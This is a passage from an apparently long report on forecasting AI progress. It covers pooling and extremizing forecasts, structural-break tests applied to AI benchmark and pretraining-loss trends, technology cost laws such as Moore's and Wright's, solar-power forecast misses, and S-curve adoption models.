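*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) and *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) model this idea mathematically. In the model, each forecaster has part of the available information, and how far to move the pooled forecast depends on how much those parts overlap. Both papers include tests on superforecasters' answers from the second year of the Good Judgment Project's tournament. Tetlock found that strong extremizing made groups in that tournament more accurate.

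Ordinary extremizing, which pushes a combined forecast away from 50%, can move forecasts of rare events in the wrong direction. Suppose the base rate for a breakthrough is 1%, and three people with completely separate evidence each arrive at 5%. Each person's evidence multiplies the odds by about 5.2, so all three together multiply the odds by about 141, which raises the probability from 1% to 59%. Ordinary extremizing would lower the forecast below 5%. The forecast should move away from what people believed before they saw their separate evidence, which is often far below 50% for an AI breakthrough. Real insiders' evidence overlaps a lot, so 59% is an upper extreme, but the correct adjustment is still upwards.

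*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, 2017) proposes another method, which tries to identify the informed minority. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. One of the paper's examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes. If 35% say no when the average prediction was 25%, "no" is surprisingly popular, and the method correctly selects it. Across several kinds of question, the method made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

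In the example with ten forecasters, the eight might predict that 5% of the group will give a probability above 10%, while the two predict 20%. The average prediction would then be 8%, but the actual share is 20%, so high forecasts are surprisingly popular. This would be a reason to move the pooled forecast towards 30%.

This method is hard to apply to AI. Company leaders announce their optimism so often that most forecasters already know a minority expects rapid progress. If the eight had also predicted 20%, there would be no surprise and the method would identify nobody. It could also wrongly pick out a group of enthusiasts who know they are in the minority but have no special information. Prelec and colleagues mostly tested it on questions that already had an answer, which is easier than forecasting.

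### Did pooling cause the misses?

Pooling forecasts usually makes them more accurate. The XPT's medians were more accurate than its individual forecasters because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, and the AI Digest survey's medians did well on most AI benchmarks. But even if pooling is the best method across dozens of questions, it can still fail on the few where a minority knows something important.

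Combining the XPT's two groups differently would not have helped much on the Olympiad gold question. An equal-weight average of their log-odds gives 4.5%, and using only the experts' forecast gives 8.6%. Some individuals may have given much higher probabilities, but most experts also gave probabilities that were too low.

The median hid more on the Millennium Prize Problems. LEAP's median expert gave 20% for 2030, but a quarter of the experts gave 50% or more and another quarter gave 10% or less, so the mean must have been between 20% and 45%. Using the mean could have made the forecast up to about twice as high. But nobody has shown that the experts in the top quarter were insiders or knew anything the others didn't.

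A panel like LEAP's also has very few insiders. Only 20 of its 339 experts worked at the leading AI developers or Nvidia. If all 20 had given forecasts below the median and then switched to certainty, the median would rise to what had been about the 56th percentile. The median can therefore hide what insiders know, but often the survey never collected that knowledge, either because the panel had few insiders or because they skipped questions on which they had inside information.

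### How to find the right weight for insiders

Forecasters could settle much of this with tournaments. Sarma and colleagues call for frequent ones on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. A fair test of inside information would also include AI company employees and seal their forecasts until the results were public. Employees couldn't use sealed forecasts to impress investors, nor would they tip off rivals, and prizes for accuracy would reward them for reporting what they believed.

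Employees should answer the same kinds of questions about their own company's models and about competitors'. If they beat superforecasters by the same margin on both, they are probably just better at forecasting AI. If they do much better on their own company's models, private information is the more likely reason. The organisers could also show the sealed forecasts to a random half of the superforecasters to measure how much seeing them helps people without inside information.

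They could then estimate a weight, w, for the insiders:

pooled log-odds = w × insiders' log-odds + (1 − w) × generalists' log-odds.

When insiders say 30% and generalists say 2%, giving the insiders' forecast a weight of 0.2 produces 3.6%, the same as the geometric mean of odds for the ten forecasters. A weight of 0.5 produces 8.6%. The organisers would choose the weight with the best log score on one year's questions and check it on the next year's, because a weight fitted to a single year could reflect one lucky breakthrough.

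Such a test wouldn't need hundreds of questions if the disagreements were this large. If insiders gave 30% and generalists 2% on each of ten independent questions, and none of the predicted events happened, the result would favour the generalists by 29 to 1. One event would leave the two groups about even, and two would favour the insiders by 15 to 1. Finding ten independent questions is the difficult part, because they would have to cover several companies, subjects and years.

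## Can structural-break models correct the forecasts?

Forecasters who can't see a company's private results have to spot a change of pace in published data. Economists have long had the same problem with growth and inflation, which also stop following their old trends. They call a change in the process that generates the data a structural break. Their methods can detect a break after it happens and improve later forecasts, but are little help in predicting the next one.

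### Why the errors share a direction

Suppose AI's time horizon doubles every seven months for two years and then every four months for a year. A forecaster fits one straight line to the logarithms of the monthly readings. The line implies a doubling time of 5.8 months, between the two true values, and is already 0.55 doublings below the latest reading. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, the forecast for a year later will be 1.5 doublings too low, which makes it a bit more than a third of the actual horizon.

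Before the break, random noise puts some readings above the trend line and some below it. After the break, the line's slope is too shallow, so the gap grows every month and new readings keep landing above the forecast. Refitting the line corrects the error slowly because old readings count as much as new ones. A single break can therefore lead to a run of forecasts that are too low, even if the forecaster had no earlier bias in that direction. If progress had slowed, the same method would have produced a run of forecasts that were too high.

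The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry, who studied why economic forecasts fail, examined a simple repair called intercept correction. The forecaster adds the model's latest error to its next forecasts. In the example, this raises the whole forecast line by 0.55 doublings and cuts next year's error from 1.5 doublings to 0.9. The correction would completely fix a jump in level, but here the line's slope is still wrong.

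Intercept correction also copies any noise in the latest reading into the forecast. The 95% interval on METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.6 doublings wide, so moving a trend line to meet it could have made the forecast worse. Averaging the last few errors gives a steadier correction but takes longer to respond to a real change.

### Testing for a break

Two lines always fit a series at least as well as one, because the second line gives the model more freedom. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raised this objection to the apparent speed-up in time horizons. A test has to show that the improvement in fit is larger than chance would produce.

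The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. The analyst fits one line to all the data and adds up the squared errors, S. The analyst then splits the data at the suspected date, fits a line to each part, and adds up the squared errors in each, S₁ and S₂. The test statistic is

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)],

where n is the number of data points and k is the number of coefficients in each line, which is two for a straight line. The first bracket is the improvement per extra coefficient, and the second measures how much noise is left. Without a break, F should be around 1.

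In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used a version of this test on a benchmark of how well AI chooses and interprets machine learning experiments. The same separate AI writes the code in every run, so the scores depend on judgement more than on programming. The main score is a compute multiplier. A model with a multiplier of 2 matches the best human expert's result with half the computing time.

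The data cover 17 frontier models. Six came out before GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on December 11, 2025, and the other 11 are GPT-5.2 and its successors. A single line through the logarithms of their multipliers explains 82% of the variation, and two lines explain 96%. Putting these rounded figures into the formula gives

F = [(0.18 − 0.04)/2] ÷ [0.04/13] ≈ 23.

The unrounded data give 26.5.

Chow's test assumes that the analyst chose the break date in advance. Jaffe and Sherburn instead tried every release date that left at least three models on each side, about a dozen, and took the one with the largest F statistic. With 12 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 46%. These tests share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

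Donald Andrews worked out the necessary correction in 1993. For a model with two coefficients and a search for a break over the middle 70% of a long series, the 5% threshold for F rises from 3.0 to about 5.9. These thresholds aren't exact for short series or for trend lines, so Jaffe and Sherburn made their own by simulating 3,000 series with no break and running the same search on each. Fewer than one in 1,000 gave an F as large as 26.5.

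The correction changed the conclusion for their other main score, which measures how good a model's final result is, regardless of how much computing it used. The largest F for that score was 7.2, also in December 2025. An ordinary Chow test would put the probability of an F that high at less than 1% if there were no break. After allowing for the search, the probability was 12%, so Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend with a doubling time of 14.6 months. The same experiments therefore show a clear break in how efficiently AI does research, but not in how good the results are.

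In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended break testing to several breaks. Their method finds the set of break dates that leaves the smallest total squared error, then tests whether each additional break improves the fit enough to justify including it. This could suit AI, where the pace of progress may have changed in 2024 and again in late 2025. But two breaks would split the 17 models between three lines, leaving fewer than six models per line on average.

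### How solid is the TasteVal break?

Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it. Both rates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 6.6 to 54 months and 1.7 to 5.0 months, but the intervals don't overlap. Claude Opus 4.5 had a multiplier of 0.12 in November 2025. Ten months later, Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, whereas extending the old trend from November would have given about 0.2.

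The date of the break is less certain than its existence. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their data, the best break was at GPT-5.2 in 48% of the samples and at GPT-5.4, released three months later, in 20%. Their interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months allows for this uncertainty, and would have been 2.3 to 4.8 months if they had treated the December break date as known. Removing the two newest models weakened the evidence for a break the most, but a break still appeared in 82% of the samples.

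Nobody could have used this method in December 2025 to show that the trend had changed, because the search requires three models after a break and the third didn't come out until March 2026. Those three models scored 0.28, 0.40 and 0.21, which doesn't look like rapid growth. Jaffe and Sherburn published their analysis in October, about ten months after the break.

It is also unclear how long the new rate will last. AI researchers used the label "invented" for any submission with a component that didn't exist in the literature, and an AI judge found no such submissions among 540. The models mostly tuned or combined known methods, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas. Their tasks also have clear scores and quick feedback, which much real research lacks.

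### How much old data to keep

Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that keeping some data from before a break can produce better forecasts, even though it biases them towards the old rate. If forecasters used only the data from after a suspected break, their trend line would depend on a few recent readings, and noise could give it almost any slope. Older data are most useful when the break is small or recent and the readings are noisy.

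Suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to four, so the true rate rises from 1.7 doublings a year to 3. A new model arrives every two months, and each measured horizon has a typical error of half a doubling. The table shows the typical error in the forecaster's estimate of the new rate, in doublings a year, assuming the old rate is known exactly.

| Time since the break | Keep the old rate | Use only new readings | Average the two |
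|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 12 months | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 24 months | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

After six months, estimating from only the new data is no better than ignoring the break, and averaging the two estimates beats both. After a year, the new data alone are best. Todd's habit of forecasting halfway between the old and new AI trends was a rough version of this averaging. With these numbers, it would work well for about eight months and be too cautious after that.

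Pesaran and Timmermann also considered averaging the forecasts from many windows, each starting at a different date, so that the forecaster doesn't have to decide exactly when the break happened. The average adapts more slowly than a forecast from the correct window, but it avoids the large errors that come from choosing a very bad window.

### How quickly could forecasters detect a change?

Ho and colleagues tested how soon they could detect a doubling in the pace of AI progress using their combined capability scale. They simulated models whose capabilities suddenly began to improve faster, while benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. They estimated each model's capability from its scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, then fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models. They flagged an acceleration if the slope after the bend was steep enough compared with the slope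 before it.

With moderate noise, this method detected a doubled pace within two to three months. Faster accelerations were hardly any easier to detect. Noise mattered much more. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

The method also gave many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Ho and colleagues call the method fairly ad hoc and recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. It detects an acceleration from the ratio of the two slopes and doesn't correct for having searched for the bend, as Andrews's method does.

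On real data, the method did not flag an acceleration, because the slope after April 2024 was 1.95 times the earlier one, just below the threshold of 2. A forecaster applying the rule strictly would have ignored the best-known acceleration in recent AI history. The estimated date of the change was also several months before reasoning models appeared, although Ho and colleagues think those models probably caused the faster progress.

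Ho and colleagues also tested a simple trend extrapolation from the start of September 2024. They deliberately chose a bad moment, just before the first reasoning models, and every later model that raised the frontier was a reasoning model. The extrapolation still only slightly underestimated the next year's progress. But small errors on a general scale can become large ones on a single benchmark. If a forecast assumes the slower of their two rates for a year and progress follows the faster one, the forecast ends up 0.34 units too low. On a benchmark with a slope α of 3.6, that would mean forecasting 50% when the actual score was 77%.

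Real breaks have taken much longer to establish than the simulated ones. The simulations had about 60 models a year, while TasteVal had 11 in the ten months from its break. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first estimate of the faster time-horizon trend, in March 2025, used only six data points. METR later confirmed the trend with more models.

### What a break doesn't reveal

A measuring scale can make a trend appear to change even when AI progress is steady. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so a steadily improving AI would pass through that range quickly and its time horizon would appear to accelerate. The frontier horizon was in this range in 2023 and 2024, so the scale could explain some of the apparent break. But the horizon's growth should then have slowed again beyond 30 minutes, and instead the horizon kept growing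 quickly to about a work week.

A break can also come from one company. In a recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts, the blogger argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled and its models took the lead, while Anthropic's pace didn't change. Anthropic had a similar speed-up in late 2025 and then took the lead. Each company accelerated once, so it would be wrong to conclude that the industry doubled its pace twice and was moving four times as fast.

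What forecasters should expect next depends on the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR tentatively attributes most of it to help from AI, which could keep increasing as the models improve. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, which would give forecasters less reason to expect the pace to rise again. A Chow test can't distinguish between these explanations because it would give the same F statistic under either.

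### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The steepest break so far is in the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures their error in predicting unseen text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, reports this loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months of progress at the new rate would have taken more than five years at the old one.

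The earlier rate was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss even though they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress between them came mostly from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

A backlog of unused research could explain this pattern. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, cites OpenAI president Greg Brockman's description of a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. On gw's account, it then fixed the problem, applied the accumulated research, and trained larger models with computing power it had not been able to use well before. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, but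 thinks METR should have included it as the default explanation. If it is right, the rapid fall will end when the backlog runs out, and a forecaster who extends the new slope will predict too large a fall.

Measurement error could also explain some of the bend. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord is concerned about this, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces. That could distort comparisons with the oldest models, but the change came almost two years before the break, so it can't easily explain the break's timing.

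Even a real break in loss doesn't imply an equal break in what AI can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining but leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. Two broad capability indexes, including Epoch AI's, don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis that METR researchers proposed in December to explain the difference. Models may vary in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which would affect the indexes but not the loss.

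Loss could still be a useful early signal, because a company can measure it before the later stages of training. Outsiders didn't see OpenAI's loss figures until nine months after the estimated break, when they already had several of the resulting models. Kaplan has since published Anthropic's loss curve too. If companies published their loss regularly, forecasters would have earlier evidence of a change, but they would still have to work out what it meant for the tasks in their questions.

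### Allowing for a break in advance

Forecasters can include a possible break in their forecasts before it happens. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every seven months, and there is a 30% chance that the doubling time is about to fall to four months. After a year, the measure will have grown about 3.3-fold at the old rate (2^(12/7)) or 8-fold at the new one (2^(12/4)). If those were the only possible results, the median forecast would be 3.3-fold, the same as if the forecaster had ignored the break.

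Actual results vary around a trend, so the table adds ordinary noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings. It compares a forecast that ignores the possible break with one that includes it.

| Growth after a year | Ignoring the break | 30% chance of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.3-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 75th percentile | 3.8-fold | 6.5-fold |
| 90th percentile | 4.3-fold | 8.7-fold |
| 95th percentile | 4.6-fold | 9.8-fold |
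| Chance of at least 8-fold growth | about 0.001% | 15% |

Including the break barely changes the median forecast but roughly doubles the 90th percentile, so the median will still be far too low if the break happens. The median starts to rise a lot only when the chance of a break approaches one half. It is 4.0-fold at a 40% chance, 5.1-fold at 50%, and 6.5-fold at 60%.

Suppose breaks like this happened in 30% of years and a forecaster knew it. The forecaster's median would be much too low in nearly every year with a break and usually slightly too high in the others. Anyone who looked only for big errors would conclude that the forecaster was biased, even if the probabilities were perfectly calibrated. We have to check the upper percentiles to tell bias from good calibration. In this example, a typical break-year result is at the forecaster's 85th percentile. The XPT's superforecasters put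 the MATH, MMLU and Olympiad results further out than that, so their low medians weren't the only problem.

Surveys can also miss the probability a forecaster gives to a break. LEAP usually doesn't ask for percentiles above the 75th. If the chance of a break in the example were 20% instead of 30%, the 75th percentile would be only 4.5-fold, and the survey would record little of the probability the forecaster gave to much faster growth.

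Widening the forecast to include a 30% chance of a break typically lowers its log score by about 0.36 points if no break happens, and raises it by about 8 points if a break happens and growth is 8-fold. The wider forecast therefore has the better expected score as long as the true chance of a break is above about 4%. A forecaster judged only on the median would get almost none of this benefit.

Break tests don't establish whether the yearly chance of a new break is 4%, 30% or some other figure. METR's time-horizon series begins in 2019. If we count two changes in the pace of AI since then, in 2024 and late 2025, the estimated chance of another in any given year is about 25%. If nostalgebraist is right that they were the same change reaching two companies at different times, the estimate is about 13%. Both estimates come from a tiny sample, and the historical rate of large discontinuities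 across all technologies is much lower. A forecaster should also allow for a slowdown, which would widen the lower tail of the forecast.

Structural-break models couldn't have helped with MATH in 2021 or with Olympiad gold, because neither had a data series to search for a break. They could have helped LEAP's panelists, whose median time-horizon forecasts in April 2026 still matched the old doubling time. By then, a break model would have given most of the weight to the newer rate.

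### The cost of false alarms

A forecaster who reacts to every possible break can easily do worse than one who ignores them. Suppose 10 out of 100 periods contain a real doubling in the pace of progress, and a detector catches 9 of them. If it has the 38% false-alarm rate that Ho and colleagues found, it will raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90 periods. Only 9 of its 43 alarms, or 21%, will be real.

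In the worked example, a forecaster who switches completely to the faster rate after a false alarm predicts 8-fold growth instead of 3.3-fold, which is too high by a factor of 2.4. Ignoring a real break makes the forecast too low by the same factor. Switching at every alarm would therefore cause 34 large errors to prevent nine. Public false alarms could also make people less willing to believe the next warning.

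The better response is to change the weight on the faster rate as evidence arrives. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% chance of a break, a new model appears every two months, and each reading has a typical error of half a doubling. If every reading lands exactly on the faster trend, the probability of a break rises to 40% after four months, 61% after six and 87% after eight. By then the median has moved most of the way to the faster forecast, and the forecaster hasn't had to predict the date of the break.

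## Can models of how technologies improve and spread do better?

A break detector can react only after a trend has changed. Researchers who study technology instead build models from decades of data on products from transistors to beer. These include models of how a technology improves, which are needed to forecast a benchmark score, and models of how it spreads, which are needed to forecast how many hospitals will use AI.

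### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now apply "Moore's law" to any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(μt).

The rate μ is negative when the technology is getting cheaper. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports a μ of −0.50 for transistors, a fall of 39% a year, and −0.03 for Japanese beer, a fall of 3% a year.

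Theodore Wright proposed a different rule for aeroplanes in 1936. Wright's law makes cost depend on experience instead of time:

cost = B × x^(−w),

where x is the total number of units ever produced, and B and w are constants. Every doubling of x cuts the cost by the same percentage.

The two laws often give the same forecast. For example, the energy supplied by solar power grew by 44% a year for 30 years, while its cost fell by about 10% a year. At that pace, cumulative production doubles every 1.9 years, so the cost fell by about 18% per doubling. Their forecasts differ only if production starts growing at a different rate. If production began to double every year, Wright's law would predict an 18% fall in cost each year, while Moore's law would still predict 10%.

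Forecasters could therefore use Wright's law to anticipate a change in pace before it shows up in the results. In AI, the closest equivalent of cumulative production may be the total computing power that companies have used for training. But forecasters would have to predict that total first, and the XPT's forecasters underestimated the cost of training runs as well as the benchmark scores.

### How far off do these laws tend to be?

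In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies. They fitted each law to the data available in an earlier year and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but predicted so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison. Forecast accuracy depended much more on the technology than on the law.

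Errors were larger for forecasts further into the future. The square root of the logarithmic error typically rose by about 0.025 a year. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction. They forecast 2 cents for 2030, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

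Farmer and Lafond treated Moore's law as a random walk. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by the usual amount, μ, plus a random shock whose effect is permanent. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest cost instead of a line through the whole history. If the forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated yearly variance, is

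[(m − 1)/(m − 3)] × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from a slight error in the estimated trend, which compounds every year. The table gives the square root of the formula, which is the typical error as a multiple of an ordinary year's fluctuation.

| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
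| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

Farmer and Lafond checked this against more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula implies, but were about 1.4 times as large, because years of unusually fast progress tended to cluster. They found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years, but over longer periods progress was slightly slower than predicted.

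Extending a trend therefore doesn't generally underpredict progress. This is more striking because Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs fell significantly over the whole period, which should have made continued progress look more common than it is. Their data also include several changes of trend, but these weren't large or frequent enough to ruin the forecasts.

They also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. If AI's time horizon followed the same relationship, with a doubling time of seven months, its growth in a typical year would differ from the trend by a factor of about 2.5. The central forecast would be 3.3-fold growth in a year, with a two-thirds chance of between 1.3-fold and 8.3-fold. Even without allowing for a structural break, there would be about a one-in-six chance of at least 8-fold growth, which is what a four-month doubling time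 produces.

This range is probably too wide, because AI's time horizon has followed its trend more closely than the relationship implies. It was also improving faster than any technology in Farmer and Lafond's data, the fastest of which was DNA sequencing. But their method doesn't depend on those numbers. Forecasters could backtest it on a few dozen old AI benchmarks and use the errors to set the range for a new benchmark with only one or two scores. That would have been useful for MATH in 2021, when there was no trend to extend.

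Using both laws adds little protection against large errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when Moore's law gives a large error, Wright's law usually gives a similar error in the same direction.

### Solar power

Solar power is the closest parallel to AI, because influential forecasts underestimated its progress for years. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2021) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from integrated assessment models, which are large simulations of the economy and energy system that governments use for climate policy.

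| | Fall per year | Cost in 2020 of a system that cost $100 in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | $77 |
| Limit that no projection reached | 6% | $54 |
| Solar's long-run trend | about 10% | $35 |
| Actual | 15% | $20 |

The long-run trend was also too slow, but it was much closer than any of the projections. A range around it would have made it easier to defend. Farmer and Lafond's formula, with their estimates for solar panels, gives roughly a one-in-five chance of a fall at least as large as the real one. This makes the method look slightly better than it should, because the estimates include data up to 2013 and are for panels instead of whole systems. Still, someone using a simple random walk would have been only mildly surprised by an outcome that lay outside all 2,905 projections.

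Way and colleagues attribute the projections' errors partly to assumptions built into the models. Many models limited how fast solar power could grow, or included a "floor cost" below which its price could never fall. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors. LEAP's panelists made similar assumptions less formally when they argued that AI's fastest progress was over or that training data was running out. Such limits may be real, but someone who assumes one needs evidence of where it is.

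Forecasters were slow to learn from these misses. pv magazine describes a comparison of 40 studies and 150 scenarios for clean energy. A few of the studies tracked the fall in solar prices from 2020 to 2022, but none predicted the steep drop that followed.

Wind power surprised specialists too. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, surveyed experts in 2015 about future costs. By 2019 and 2020, costs had fallen below the experts' low estimates, to which they had given a 10% chance. For onshore wind, each doubling of production had recently cut costs by 35% to 46%, two to four times the long-run figure. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds a similar change in space launch, where costs follow Wright's law very closely but have fallen more with each doubling since about 2010. Forecasts based on Wright's law can therefore be wrong even when forecasters know how much an industry will produce.

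Some energy technologies have also progressed more slowly than expected. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of US nuclear costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, and the XPT's forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. As a group, energy forecasters underestimated the technologies that were improving exponentially and overestimated some that weren't. Simple trend models avoid some of both errors, because they forecast flat costs for a technology with no record of falling costs.

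### Experts against simple models

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng and colleagues compared experts' forecasts with those of simple models for six technologies: nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolyser, the machines that make hydrogen from water. They took experts' past estimates of each technology's cost in 2019 and made forecasts as of the same period with four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws.

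The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost than the experts' were for five of the six technologies. The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges also contained the actual cost much more often, because the experts' ranges were too narrow, though some of the experts' ranges did include it.

But the models were biased in the same direction as the experts. For five of the six technologies, median forecasts were higher than the actual cost. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector at once. The six technologies are therefore no more independent of one another than AI benchmarks are. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from CMCC, a research institute that took part in the study, adds that the comparison covered ten years at most and doesn't prove that models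 will usually beat experts.

If the same holds for AI, replacing forecasters' judgment with a fitted trend would reduce the errors and produce ranges that better reflect the uncertainty, but the medians would still be too low during an acceleration. On LEAP's time-horizon question, a model using the old trend would have given a forecast as low as the experts' median, though a proper range around it could have extended much higher.

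### Why early adoption curves level off too soon

A technology can't keep winning new users at the same percentage rate forever, so models of adoption need a ceiling. The simplest is the logistic equation. If N is the number of users, M is the ceiling and r is the early growth rate, then

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/M).

When N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the number of users grows exponentially. Growth slows as N approaches M, which gives an S-shaped curve.

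The Bass model, which marketers use to forecast sales of new products, separates two reasons for adopting:

dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N).

Some people adopt a product on their own initiative, at rate p. Others copy existing users, so their rate, qN/M, rises as the product spreads. The last bracket is the number of people who haven't adopted the product yet.

M is very hard to estimate from early data. The table shows three curves for a service that starts with one million users and reaches about ten million in four years. The middle column is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 million. The columns on either side are the best fits to the middle column's first five values under different assumptions about the ceiling.

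| Year | Ceiling of 30 million | Ceiling of 100 million | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| 8 | 26 | 55 | 102 |
| 10 | 29 | 80 | 324 |

For the first five readings, the curves stay within about 5% of one another, and ordinary measurement error could easily hide the difference. By year ten, the highest forecast is 11 times the lowest.

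*Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) found that the fitted ceiling on adoption tends to be too low. It was often close to the number of people who had already adopted the product by the last date in the data, so the market looked nearly full, and analysts had to raise their estimate as more people adopted it. Across 12 real innovations, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% for every 10% rise in the observed number of adopters.

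Van den Bulte and Lilien then simulated products that followed the Bass model exactly. The standard fitting method still put the ceiling up to 20% too low and the imitation rate, q, up to 30% too high. Since the model was correct, the errors came from having too little data for the number of unknowns. Adding parameters to make the model more realistic made the estimates drift more.

This resembles the AI forecasters' error of expecting progress to slow soon after the latest result. But *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, a later analysis, found that the estimates can also drift in the opposite direction, depending on whether the product's real adoption curve is lopsided. In either case, an S-curve fitted to early data is a poor guide to a market's eventual size. Fitting one to AI companies' sales would have been an unreliable way to correct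 the low revenue forecasts for 2025.

### An S-curve for AI

Benchmark scores also follow S-curves, with a known ceiling of about 100% but an uncertain start to the steep section. Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably makes the newest benchmarks look harder than they are, because most models tested on them score near zero, where the curve is flat. A forecaster who relied on those difficulty estimates would predict high scores later than they actually arrive. This could affect any benchmark in its first year, when tournaments often include questions about it.

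Time horizons have no fixed ceiling, so a forecaster who expects them to level off has to estimate where. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) tried this in February in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, using METR's data on 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025. They fitted a single S-curve and found that its midpoint, where growth starts to slow, had already passed on June 6, 2025.

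Ge and colleagues' S-curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential curve, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But the comparison favours the S-curve because they measured errors in plain units of time, which makes the few longest horizons dominate the result. METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10% error counted equally for short and long horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curves only on data they had used to fit them.

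They also fitted a second model, in which a system's horizon depends on two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

"Base" is the ability a model gets from its size and training data. "Reasoning" is the ability it gets from training to work through problems step by step, and it counts as zero for models without that training. Each component follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues estimated that base ability passed the midpoint of its curve in November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its midpoint in June 2026. This model's projections were close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levelled off.

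METR's later results allow a rough check. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. GPT-5, released two months after the single curve's midpoint, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours. If horizons instead doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, their long-run rate, they would reach about ten hours by November 2026.

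| Forecast or result | Time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | less than about 5 hours |
| Base and reasoning curves | less than about 10 hours |
| Seven-month doubling | about 10 hours |
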